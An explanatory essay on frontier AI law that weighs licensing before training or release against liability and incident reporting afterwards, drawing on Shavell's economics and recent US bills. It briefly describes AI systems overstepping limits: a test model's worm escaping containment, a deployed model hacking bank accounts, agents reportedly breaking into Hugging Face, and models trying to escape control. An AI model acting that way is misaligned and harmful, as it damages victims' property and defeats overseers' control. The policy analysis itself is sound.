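# Licensing Before Release versus Liability and Incident Reporting Afterwards in Frontier AI Law

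## What the law can do before and after an AI model causes harm

Frontier AI law places legal duties on companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These duties are meant to limit severe harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or a model acting outside anyone's control. Frontier AI law is one part of a much larger body of AI legislation. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI.

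Lawyers divide rules by timing. An ex ante rule is a legal duty that a company must meet before it starts an activity or before a harm occurs. An ex post rule attaches a legal consequence to a harm, incident or breach that has already happened. Public argument about frontier AI often presents a choice between requiring licences before release and relying on liability and incident reports afterwards. The division is useful, but most real instruments combine elements of both, and people do not always use "before" to refer to the same event.

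### Which models and companies the law covers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. The report's examples from March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Newer models overtook both within months, so a statute cannot simply list the models it covers.

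Legislators usually count training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The common threshold in American frontier legislation is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach it in about 116 days of running continuously. Drafters like compute because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do, but for the same reason it is only a rough guide to danger. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and they advise lawmakers to provide a way to change both the number and what it measures. Some laws add a revenue test, which spares smaller firms the heaviest duties. A company above these thresholds is a frontier developer.

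### One model from training to lawsuit

A licence is permission from a public authority that a company needs before it can legally train or release a model. Under a licensing law, a developer planning to train a model above the threshold would have to submit its plans to officials and wait for their decision before it began training.

A lighter law might only require the developer to publish a safety framework, which is its plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. No official has to approve the plan. Publicity gives the developer a reason to follow it, and the statute may also penalize the developer for ignoring it.

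The developer also owes a duty of care, which means it must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already imposes this duty on everyone without an AI statute, and that the duty covers how a developer builds, stores and releases a model. A legislature can go further and write a specific duty into statute for the state to enforce, as California's legislature tried to do in SB 1047.

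After training ends, the company's engineers start using the model internally to write code and run experiments, and its safety staff test it for dangerous abilities. This is a natural time for an audit, in which an outside examiner checks whether the developer's tests and safeguards comply with its safety framework or the law. The examiner may be a government body, a commercial firm or an independent verification organisation, which is a private body that the government has approved for the task.

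An AI model can cause serious harm before it is released. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt an unreleased model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. In July 2026, a real evaluation caused harm when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

Suppose the imaginary developer avoids this and wants to release the model. The release might need separate approval from a licensing authority. An insurer asked to cover part of the developer's possible losses could also demand particular safeguards, or refuse cover, before anyone has suffered a loss.

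Some weeks after release, a user tells the model to make money, and it starts hacking into bank accounts. The developer's monitoring staff catch it before any money moves. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused severe harm but did not. If the law covers near misses, the developer must file an incident report, usually by a fixed deadline, to tell a public authority what happened. A court or authority with the power to do so might also issue a stop order, suspending the model's use while engineers look for the cause. An authority could also issue a stop order before release, halting training or internal use because of an alarming test result.

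The developer's repair is inadequate, and a criminal uses the model to build a worm that destroys millions of dollars' worth of property. The victims sue to hold the developer liable, which means legally responsible for paying for the harm. Liability has two main forms. Under negligence, the victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care.

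Documents written before the harm matter a great deal in a lawsuit. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they generally give heavy weight to a company's departure from industry safety standards. The framework that the developer published before training may therefore be used as evidence of the precautions it knew it should take, and an incident report may show that it had a warning. Most viable claims settle before a final judgment, which can take years or even decades. If the damages exceed everything the developer owns, it is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full award, and the prospect of the award only partly deterred it.

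### Why "before" and "after" are not two camps

Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish three ways the law can push developers towards safer conduct. Regulation can make a safety practice compulsory, officials can punish a company that disregards it, and courts can order the company to pay if harm follows. Punishment for disregarding a rule doesn't fit neatly into a before-and-after scheme, because it follows the breach but may come long before any harm, or without any harm at all. Every ex ante rule depends on such punishment. For example, a duty to publish a safety framework would have little effect if a developer could ignore it without penalty.

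A licensing authority needs to monitor a model after approving it, and needs some power to suspend the licence, because the approval rests on tests of the model as it was at the time. The developer may later connect the model to new tools or train it further, and users will use it in ways that no tester tried.

Courts impose liability after harm occurs, but a developer that expects to pay for the damage a worm causes has reason to spend money on containment while the model is still in the laboratory. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore class tort as both responsive and preventive, because it compensates people after an injury and the threat of it encourages prevention now. They class incident reporting as mainly responsive, which is fair for the reported event, but the report also serves as advance warning for the next model. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar case for what they call adverse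 event reporting, since regulators who learn what goes wrong in use can apply their existing powers or discover that they need new ones.

A useful way to compare these laws is to ask what event triggers a duty and when that duty changes what a developer does. A lawsuit requires an injury, but the prospect of one may have its largest effect on safety years earlier, when the developer sets its budget.

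### Before training, before release and before harm

An authority can step in before training or before release, and treating these as one moment causes a good deal of confusion. Before training, it can look at the planned compute, the developer's security and its record with earlier models, but it can only forecast what the new model will be able to do. A check before release is more informative because officials or auditors can test the model itself. But by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months, and a thief may have had months to steal it.

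"Before harm" covers a longer and less definite period. In the case of the escaped worm, harm occurs during testing, so a law that required approval only before release would have applied too late. In the case of the bank accounts, the model is already in public use, but a quick report and a stop order could still come before anyone lost money. A rule that applies after release can therefore still prevent harm.

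Ex ante rules are also easy to confuse with licensing. A duty to publish a safety framework before release is an ex ante rule, even though no official has to approve the release. A legislator can therefore oppose licensing and still vote for other duties that apply before release.

### One try or many

The dispute over timing rests on a disagreement about what the worst failure would look like. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, authors of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold the one-try view that the decisive failure could be irrecoverable, so safety must be right the first time. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they use "Before" for the period in which an AI is too weak to kill its makers or resist correction, and "After" for the period in which a superintelligence could kill everyone if it preferred to. Engineers can run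 tests only Before, but their methods have to work After. They compare this to making a colleague mock dictator of a town to learn how he would behave as real dictator of a country. The trial reveals little, because he knows that the townspeople can still throw him out. Yudkowsky had already made the argument about the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He grants that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, and he does not claim that the problem is impossible in principle. He thinks people would solve it within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, but that nobody could learn from an error that killed everyone.

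OpenAI has given the best-known statement of the many-try view, which holds that failures will mostly be partial and survivable, so developers and the law can learn from them. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to arrive in a single leap, but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that if progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the present one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. An earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, argued that a gradual transition would also give institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it while the stakes were relatively low. However, OpenAI says lessons from earlier models are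 useful but not definitive for later ones, and it lists irrecoverable loss among the possible outcomes. Learning from release also doesn't require releasing quickly. *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (Fortune, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, objected to the company's use of its 2019 model GPT-2 as an example of its older, more cautious thinking. He argued that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment then, because it released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step.

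The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on society than on the developer to limit harm from AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. It also argues that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. A 2026 follow-up from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, the effort to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands. It argues that nonproliferation is brittle because everything depends on one chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. It also objects that extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harms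 rather than demonstrated ones. But it concedes that resilience requires work and money from far more people, and that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

Each view seems to favor a different kind of law. If the decisive failure leaves no courts, plaintiffs or legislature, an ex post rule cannot be applied. If failures are mostly survivable, each one provides facts that the drafters of an ex ante rule would have had to guess. Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that prevention is worth more when a harm is hard to reverse, but that it requires lawmakers to predict harms and risks sweeping too broadly. A responsive rule, they note, lets lawmakers learn from actual harms, but only after people have been hurt. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Narayanan and Kapoor as supporters of the ex post approach. How well each view supports its preferred law depends partly on economics.

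Yudkowsky argues for law in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), but he and Soares do not rely on licensing. They doubt that a realistic regulator could recognise when impressive test results still fell short, so their *Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would ban anyone from building superintelligence. Even that ban would have to operate partly after the fact, and in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they insist on monitoring and strict enforcement against countries that defy it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does want prior checks. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he calls for AI companies' voluntary commitments to become widely mandated "safety bars for continued development", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Such a bar could apply before a developer trains its next model, which is earlier than many proposals for approval before release.

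## When prevention beats compensation, and when it does not

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) named four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control accidents better: who knows more about the risk, the private party or the public authority; whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do; how likely it is to escape a lawsuit; and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought that society had, on the whole, chosen sensibly between the two, relying mainly on lawsuits for ordinary accidents and on direct regulation for activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. For frontier AI, some of the four factors favor regulation and others favor liability.

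### Who knows more about the risk

Liability leaves safety decisions to the party that expects to pay, so it works best when that party understands the risk better than officials do. A frontier developer usually does, because its engineers know how they trained the model and have watched it fail in tests that outsiders did not see. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect large gaps in information and technical skill between regulators and AI companies, and see this as a reason to keep tort law. A court can judge a particular precaution after harm occurs, while a regulator has to keep rewriting its requirements as the technology changes.

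A developer can know a great deal about its model and still have little idea how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. It has no record of past catastrophes to calculate the odds from, and it has commercial reasons to prefer a low estimate. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the result to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Suppose five developers estimate the chance that a new kind of model will cause a disaster, and their guesses run from 0.1% to 3%. Under liability alone, the developer that guessed 0.1% has the least reason to hold back, even if the true figure is 2%. A rule that binds all five regardless of their estimates avoids this problem.

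Liability can also discourage a company from investigating a danger, since a plaintiff could later use the company's own records against it in a negligence suit. A regulator can require the investigation and compare test results from every developer. It may also have intelligence about would-be attackers that no company has. The state may therefore be better placed to judge how much a fix to a model matters, even if the developer knows best how to make it.

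### Whether the developer could pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when society would be better off without it, and may then spend too little on safety.

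In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and L is the loss if an accident happens. Society does best when the firm chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral firm with assets y smaller than L will instead minimise x + p(x)y. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and if its assets are below a certain level, it takes none.

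A hypothetical developer with $50bn in assets can spend $2bn on better containment for a new model. This would cut the chance of the model causing $1,000bn of harm from 1% to 0.2%, reducing the expected harm from $10bn to $2bn and saving society $8bn. But the developer can lose at most $50bn, so its expected liability falls only from $0.5bn to $0.1bn. It skips the precaution because the $0.4bn saving is less than the $2bn the precaution costs.

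Now suppose the harm would be $10bn and the precaution cuts its chance from 30% to 5%. The developer could pay for that harm in full, so the precaution saves the developer as much as it saves society, $2.5bn in expected losses, and the developer buys it. Liability therefore leads the developer to take the precaution that saves society $1.25 per dollar spent, but not the one against the larger harm, which would have saved $4 per dollar.

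The gap is somewhat narrower under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care escapes liability. If courts regarded the containment system as reasonable care, the developer facing the $1,000bn harm would weigh the system's $2bn cost against its whole expected liability of $0.5bn, and would still reject the system. It would adopt the system only if it had more than $200bn in assets, compared with more than $250bn under strict liability.

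Some developers may now be worth more than that. An autumn 2026 opinion article on the news site Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion. If a disaster would wipe out that value, the company's owners have a strong reason to buy the precaution, even if nobody sues. A rich company could also pay for some harms that the law calls catastrophic. California's SB 53, a frontier AI statute enacted in 2025, sets the threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 billion from a single incident.

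The judgment-proof problem is therefore weaker for the richest developers than many advocates of licensing suppose. It remains serious for smaller developers, and for harms that run to many trillions of dollars or millions of lives. A high share price is also an unreliable source of compensation, because it depends on future profits that the disaster might end. According to the same article, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, so suppliers might compete with victims for its remaining assets. Even a company that could pay may not have to, because judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms when they think an "enormous" or "indeterminate" bill would be unfair, as Van der Merwe and colleagues note.

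Direct regulation solves only part of this problem. Shavell points out that a safety rule makes a firm take care but doesn't make it pay for the expected harm that remains, so the firm may still engage in too much of the risky activity. If a regulator ordered the illustrative developer to install the containment system, the remaining 0.2% chance would still cost society $2bn in expectation, of which the developer would bear only $0.1bn. With the $2bn precaution included, the model is worth building only if its benefits exceed $4bn. But if the developer collects all the benefits itself, it will build the model whenever they exceed $2.1bn. A licensing authority could refuse permission for a model whose benefits fall between those two figures, while an official enforcing a safety standard could not. To do so, the authority would have to estimate the model's benefits as well as its dangers, including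 benefits to people other than the developer.

Shavell reviewed several other remedies and found drawbacks in each. Legislators could require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out firms that could have paid for the expected harm. They could extend liability to a parent company, which helps if the parent has money and can control the firm. Criminal penalties may deter people who have no more money to lose, but they are costly to impose. Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay for its expected harm in advance, but unless insurers can see how careful the firm is, it may take less care than before.

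### Lawsuits that never come, and the cost of checking

A developer will also discount a harm if it expects nobody to sue successfully. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved or whose model it was. If she does, she must still connect her loss to something the developer did, and other companies may have modified or hosted the model in between. Election interference may leave nobody with an injury that a court would recognise. Curl and Rozenshtein add that a loss can be enormous in total but too small for any one victim to take to court, and that people who cannot afford lawyers are especially likely to go uncompensated.

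A developer that expects to escape liability some of the time may not take the precaution in the second illustrative case. The precaution against the $10bn harm costs $2bn, and it saves the developer $2.5bn only if the developer is certain to pay when harm occurs. If the developer expects to escape a quarter of the time, the saving drops to just under $1.9bn and the precaution no longer looks worthwhile.

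Liability therefore works poorly for small, scattered harms, which often go unlitigated, and for the very largest harms, which exceed what the defendant owns. It should work best for harms that are large enough for someone to trace and small enough for the developer to pay for. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like such a case, because the victim is a company and the developer, OpenAI, is known and could presumably cover the loss.

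Liability normally costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after someone has been harmed, whereas regulators check firms whether or not anything has gone wrong. Shavell (2012) used a simple model to show that this gives negligence an inherent cost advantage. With fewer cases to examine, courts can also look at each one more closely. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give the example of felling a tree in a private yard, where the threat of a neighbour's lawsuit costs far less than a permit system for every tree. Air pollution is the opposite case, since suits by each person who breathes the air against each polluter would be prohibitively expensive.

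Frontier AI is very different from tree-felling on this factor, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and a staff of expert inspectors would cost little compared with the precautions in the examples above. The bigger drawbacks of prior approval are delay and mistaken refusals, which depend on how well anyone can test a model.

### Why a safety rule and a lawsuit can work together

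A legislature weighing the four factors can choose both prevention and compensation, and Kolstad and colleagues observed that governments usually do. For example, an American drug company must test a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration licenses it, and it also faces strict product liability afterwards. Shavell had already argued that a combination could do better than either alone, because some firms cannot pay for the harm they cause and some are never sued. In the published version of their paper, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that firms don't know in advance what a court will regard as reasonable care.

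In the 1987 version, a firm that takes precaution x pays C(x) for it, and expected accident costs are A(x). With probability R(x), a court later finds the precaution inadequate and makes the firm pay for the accident. The firm therefore minimises C(x) + R(x)A(x), whereas the socially best precaution minimises C(x) + A(x).

A little more precaution reduces both the expected harm and the firm's chance of having to pay for it, though the firm values the reduction in harm only in proportion to that chance. When the legal standard is almost certain, a small extra effort can free the firm from liability, so the firm may take more care than society needs. When the standard is very uncertain, the same effort hardly changes the firm's chance of losing in court, so the firm takes too little care. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of a settled standard and genetic engineering as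 an unsettled one. Frontier AI resembles genetic engineering in this respect, since van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law in 2024 on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models.

A compulsory minimum standard corrects the shortfall. Kolstad and colleagues also concluded that if firms face liability as well, the minimum should be lower than the level a regulator would choose without liability, because the fear of a lawsuit will push firms somewhat above it. The regulator should demand the full socially optimal level of precaution only when a firm has no chance of facing a judgment.

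That exception closely fits the one-try view. If a failure would leave no functioning courts, the developer would never face a judgment, so any caution the law induces must come from a rule imposed beforehand. For survivable failures, a legislator who trusts the courts can reasonably accept a less demanding rule.

The theory has needed some correction since 1990. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument requires one further premise, which they considered mild. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* supports combining the tools on other grounds, for cases in which potential victims can reduce their own exposure and money compensates them only in part, as with death or serious injury. But Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that a combination can be worse than regulation alone. In their model, both courts and regulators make mistakes about whether a firm needed to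 take a precaution. If the activity's benefit to society exceeds the expected harm from too little care, it may be efficient to replace lawsuits with regulation altogether. Someone who expects AI to bring enormous benefits could use this argument to support a licence that also protects its holder from liability.

### What a survivable failure teaches

So far the examples have treated each harm as a single event. Suppose instead that developers will release two generations of a model, and that there is a 20% chance that their shared training method has a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, each generation will cause $10bn of harm unless the developers spend $3bn on a fix for that generation. Nobody can tell whether the flaw exists without releasing a model. (These figures are illustrative too.)

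A legislature could require the fix from the start, at a cost of $6bn for the two generations, or it could wait. If it waits and the flaw exists, which has a 20% chance, the first generation causes $10bn of harm and the developers then spend $3bn to protect the second. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $2.6bn, less than half the cost of requiring the fix from the start. If the developers learned nothing from the first failure and suffered a second, the expected cost would be $4bn, so learning from the first failure saves an expected $1.4bn.

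If the first failure instead kills everyone, its lesson is worth nothing, because nobody is left to build a second generation. The loss also includes everything that would have happened afterwards. Waiting would still cost less than the $6bn rule only if that entire loss came to less than $30bn, and nobody would value human survival so low.

The example assumes that the second model fails in the same way as the first, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the decisive failure to repeat an earlier one. If the fix has only a 50% chance of working on the second generation, the lesson is worth $0.4bn, and at 30% it is worth nothing. So people can agree that nearly all failures will be survivable and still disagree about whether developers can learn from them how to avoid an unsurvivable one.

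A lesson is also of little use if it comes too late or stays with one company. Developers may release several new models before a court reaches judgment, and a settlement may leave no public finding about what went wrong. An incident report filed within days is more likely to reach the people building the next model. The need to learn from failure is therefore a better argument for incident reporting than for liability. Curl and Rozenshtein also point out that some harms, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, may happen too fast for anyone to intervene.

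### Does fear of catastrophe lead to licensing?

People who fear an irrecoverable failure can support both licensing and liability, as the Common Dreams article does. It argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody could pay for an existential one. It therefore calls on Congress to require a federal licence before a frontier developer can sell shares to the public, with independent evaluation before deployment and a power to pause training. It also calls for insurance, compensation funds and personal liability for directors who override safety findings.

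The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that liability is the most suitable tool for many of the most pressing AI risks because people disagree so deeply about them. A legislature has to reach some agreement about the danger before it can pass a strict safety rule. Under liability, it can leave the question open, since developers will pay according to the harm that actually occurs. Weil adds that a company has little reason to keep improving safety once a regulator has approved its model, while the threat of liability lasts as long as the model is in use.

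His argument is limited by the judgment-proof problem. Strict liability makes developers bear the full social cost of their models only until they run out of money, and it requires a surviving plaintiff. (Weil has separately proposed punitive damages to deal with harms too large for anyone to pay.) But someone who fears catastrophe can still have good reason to support liability for smaller harms. Suppose the same $2bn containment system protects against both harms in the earlier example. A developer considering only the $1,000bn harm would skip the system, but it would buy it to avoid the $10bn harm, which would also protect society from the larger one. Whether this works for frontier AI depends on how much the precautions overlap. Better security against theft probably helps with both kinds of harm, but a filter that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice does nothing to contain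 a model that is trying to escape.

Fear of an irrecoverable failure can also lead people to want something stricter than licensing, as it does for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban. Licensing reduces the risk only to the extent that examiners can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and a regulator who approves one dangerous model may be unable to correct the mistake.

Someone who thinks society will get many tries at managing AI's risks might still want strict controls in one area. Curl and Rozenshtein generally advise lawmakers to strengthen society's defences instead of restricting what AI can do, but they make an exception for nuclear weapons because they see no workable defence against them. The same reasoning could apply to biological weapons. An engineered pandemic could spread before anyone identified its source and cause more damage than any developer could pay for. Someone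 who is relaxed about chatbots and coding agents could therefore want an authority to check whether each new model helps with such weapons, and leave other risks to reporting and liability. The check would be hard to design because the knowledge of virology that might help an attacker also helps people who make vaccines.

Defenders of liability reasonably reply that regulators are as ignorant as courts and must decide earlier. Weil argues that an approval system depends on officials who can separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while experts still disagree. A judge ruling after the harm at least knows what the model did, whom it hurt and which precaution the developer left out.

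But a judge knows these things only because the harm has happened. Liability prevents harm only if the developer predicts, before release, what a court will later decide. At that point the developer knows almost as little as the regulator and has more to gain from optimism. A regulator can also order tests that add to what everyone knows. If the failure is final, no judge will be able to look back on it.

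A regulator does not always need precise figures, but it does need a rough idea of how bad the worst outcome could be, and experts still disagree about that. In the first illustrative case, the $2bn precaution would still pay for itself if it cut the chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points, instead of the 0.8 the developer expected. But if the worst outcome were a $10bn loss instead of a $1,000bn one, even the full 0.8-point reduction would save society only $80 million in expectation, and the rule would waste more than $1.9bn.

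## Licensing: requiring approval before a model is trained or released

A licensing authority has to decide whether to approve a particular company or model with only a rough idea of the danger. Governments already make such decisions about banks, airlines, power stations and medicines. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a common pattern in these industries, in which a company needs permission before it starts, reports regularly to the government, and follows safety rules. No American statute requires such permission for frontier models, though two senators have proposed something close to it. China already requires many AI services to pass a check before the public can use them.

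### From application to revocation

A licensing law has to define who must apply. A compute threshold can apply before training. A capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, is closer to the danger, but nobody can apply it until the model has been built and tested. A third option is to base the requirement on the company. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill on nuclear risks from AI, would cover developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. That test covers all of a rich company's models, including small ones, but it misses a newcomer that builds something dangerous with less money.

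An application to train would describe the planned training run, the data centre and the developer's defences against theft. An application to release would add evidence about the finished model. Much of this evidence would come from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

Because test scores don't explain why a model is safe enough to release, an authority could ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A developer making the first argument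 about biological weapons would have to show that the model failed the relevant tasks and that the testers had tried hard enough to bring out its abilities. An official can then challenge a particular step. The drawback is that the applicant writes the case and chooses what to include.

The authority also needs a standard for deciding applications, since no useful model is free of risk. It might ask whether the remaining risk is below a fixed level, or whether the benefits justify it. Evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive, and the burden of proof then determines the outcome. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for dangerous help with weapons, but could no longer rule this out. It released the model with stricter safeguards. An authority would have had to refuse the application if the law required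 the developer to prove that the model was below the threshold, but approve it if officials had to prove that it was above.

Most real decisions would probably fall between those two, as Anthropic's own did. An authority could approve a model for vetted customers only, or forbid connecting it to certain tools. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests conditions that continue after release, including monitoring of user requests and model outputs. The licence should also define which changes require a new application. Otherwise, a developer could keep improving a model until it no longer resembled the version the authority approved.

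If the authority suspends a licence, the developer needs a way to appeal, and the law must settle whether the suspension stays in force during the appeal. If it does, a developer whose licence was suspended by mistake loses business while it waits. If it doesn't, the public bears any risk from the model until the appeal is decided.

### Licensing the developer, the training run or the release

Anderljung and colleagues point out that a government can license either an activity or the company that carries it out. Licensing a developer works like licensing a bank. Officials check the company's security, staff and procedures once, then inspect the company for as long as it operates. They don't have to decide whether each new model is safe. This makes the system faster, but a well-run company could release a dangerous model that no outsider has examined.

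A training licence applies to a single training run. It is most useful for preventing theft, because officials can require good security before there is a model to steal. Approval at this stage is less common in other industries, but Anderljung and colleagues give two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register, assess their security and accept inspections.

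A release licence resembles the approval of a new drug. Examiners can test the finished model, but their review comes too late to prevent the model from being stolen while the developer is using it internally.

A law can require licences at more than one stage. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and would apply again before offering it to customers. A simpler version requires only a release licence but makes it depend on how the developer trained the model. This gives the developer a reason to take care from the start, but an official who finds poor security at the release stage cannot undo a theft that has already happened.

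### The proposals of 2023 and after

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to a Senate subcommittee creating an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation that September. Under it, an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, with conditions including testing before release and incident reporting.

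Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious, although several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They thought licensing was appropriate only for the riskiest activities, where other regulation looked inadequate, and warned that requiring it for the models of 2023 could be too burdensome. They wanted governments to invest first in standards, tests and expert staff. They thought that if models began to threaten public safety on a large scale, a release licence alone might not be enough, and a development licence could usefully supplement it.

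In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale responded to present harms such as discrimination and manipulation by proposing that high-risk AI be unlawful by default until its developer justifies it. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. Their proposal covers far more than frontier models, including systems that sort job applicants.

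Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over, on request, the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it). A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, less than 2% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $20bn, but the bill sets no maximum.

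Under the bill, a developer that cooperates fully with testing may release its model even if the tests go badly, because the department must give it a report on the risks but cannot block the release. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests, so an official who wanted to hold back a model might argue that the developer had not finished participating. A court would then have to decide what "participate" means. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, even though it gives the department no formal regulatory power, and expects it to grow into active regulation.

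The bill is meant to inform permanent law. The department would have 90 days to start testing and 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation, including licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department must also develop options that include "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seems likely to arise. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that officials could nationalize a model they judged too dangerous, and that this would discourage innovation. This overstates the bill, which only requires the department to propose options.

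The bill's weaknesses are more practical. The tests are supposed to measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include attacks on infrastructure, but also the erosion of competition and healthy labor markets, which no laboratory test could predict. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any behaviour contrary to instructions, so it might cover a chatbot that answers in the wrong language. The department can propose a new threshold to replace 10^26 operations, but Congress must pass a joint resolution before it takes effect. The bill also provides no new money. Smith thinks the Energy Department is a plausible licensing authority because of its national laboratories, supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets, but he also thinks any such body needs expert staff, its own computing resources and the ability to act fast.

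The bill has been before the Senate Commerce Committee since its introduction. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, citing the summer's break-ins by AI agents (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past the November election, and by the end of the month wider Senate talks on AI safety had stalled too (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce this one in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November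 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though that does not guarantee support for this approach. Several newer federal bills rely instead on audits, reports and emergency orders.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to file with the state any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people before offering it to the public. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Providers file through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs a lighter registration with the local office.

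By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals include 133 filings and 224 registrations added in September and October. Providers must display the filed model's name and number where users can see them.

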